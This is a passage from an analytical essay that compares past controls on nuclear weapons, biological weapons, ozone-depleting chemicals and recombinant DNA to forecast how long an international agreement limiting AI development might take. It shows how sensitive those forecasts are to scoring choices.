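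Over four years of talks, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 4, and one that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 256. In the faster case, a limit that negotiators drafted at the start could be obsolete by the signing, unless members can tighten it without a new round of ratification, as they can under the Montreal Protocol.

### A worked comparison

One way to try to avoid these arguments is to score technologies on features that should make control easier, as the table does for four of the technologies with known dates. A score of 2 means the feature favours control, and 0 means it hinders control. The length of talks is measured from the start of serious negotiations to signature, except for recombinant DNA, where it is measured from the call for a pause to the American guidelines.

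| Technology | Easy to detect | Few makers | Substitutes available | Total | Recognition to binding rule | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 25 years | 3 years |
| Biological weapons | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50 years | 3 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 years | 9 months |
| Recombinant DNA | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 years | 2 years |

The scores are rough judgements. Nuclear weapons get 1 for detection because outsiders can spot tests and large plants but not stored warheads. Biological weapons get 2 for substitutes because the United States could rely on its nuclear arsenal instead.

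The totals don't predict how long control takes. Nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA both score 3, but one took about eight times as long as the other. Biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals both score 4, but took 50 and 14 years respectively.

Matching AI to the most similar case, feature by feature, looks more promising. The closest case is the one with the smallest total difference across the three scores. But the result depends on what the agreement would limit and how the forecaster scores it:

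| What the agreement would limit | Easy to detect | Few makers | Substitutes available | Closest case | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the most advanced models, if governments think nothing can replace them | 1 | 2 | 0 | Nuclear weapons | 25 years |
| The same training, if chips report their use and weaker models are good enough for most purposes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Ozone-depleting chemicals | 14 years |
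| Smaller models that dozens of groups can build out of sight | 0 | 1 | 1 | Recombinant DNA | 3 years |

All three sets of scores are defensible, but they give forecasts that differ by a factor of eight. The last forecast is also perverse, because the kind of AI that is hardest to control gets the shortest forecast. The scores leave out the biologists' willingness to accept rules, which probably mattered more than any of the three features.

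Averaging all four cases makes the three forecasts agree closely, but the result still depends on which cases the forecaster included. If each case has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + its difference from AI), the forecasts become 24, 22 and 21 years. They are close mainly because the weights have little effect, since a plain average of the four cases is 23 years. That plain average falls to 14 years without biological weapons and rises to 30 without recombinant DNA.

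The choice of case matters much less once serious talks have begun. From that point, the four cases took between nine months and three years, so the longest took four times as long as the shortest. Measured from recognition of the danger, the longest took 17 times as long. Counting from the start of talks leaves out the time it took for governments to want a result, which varied most between the cases.
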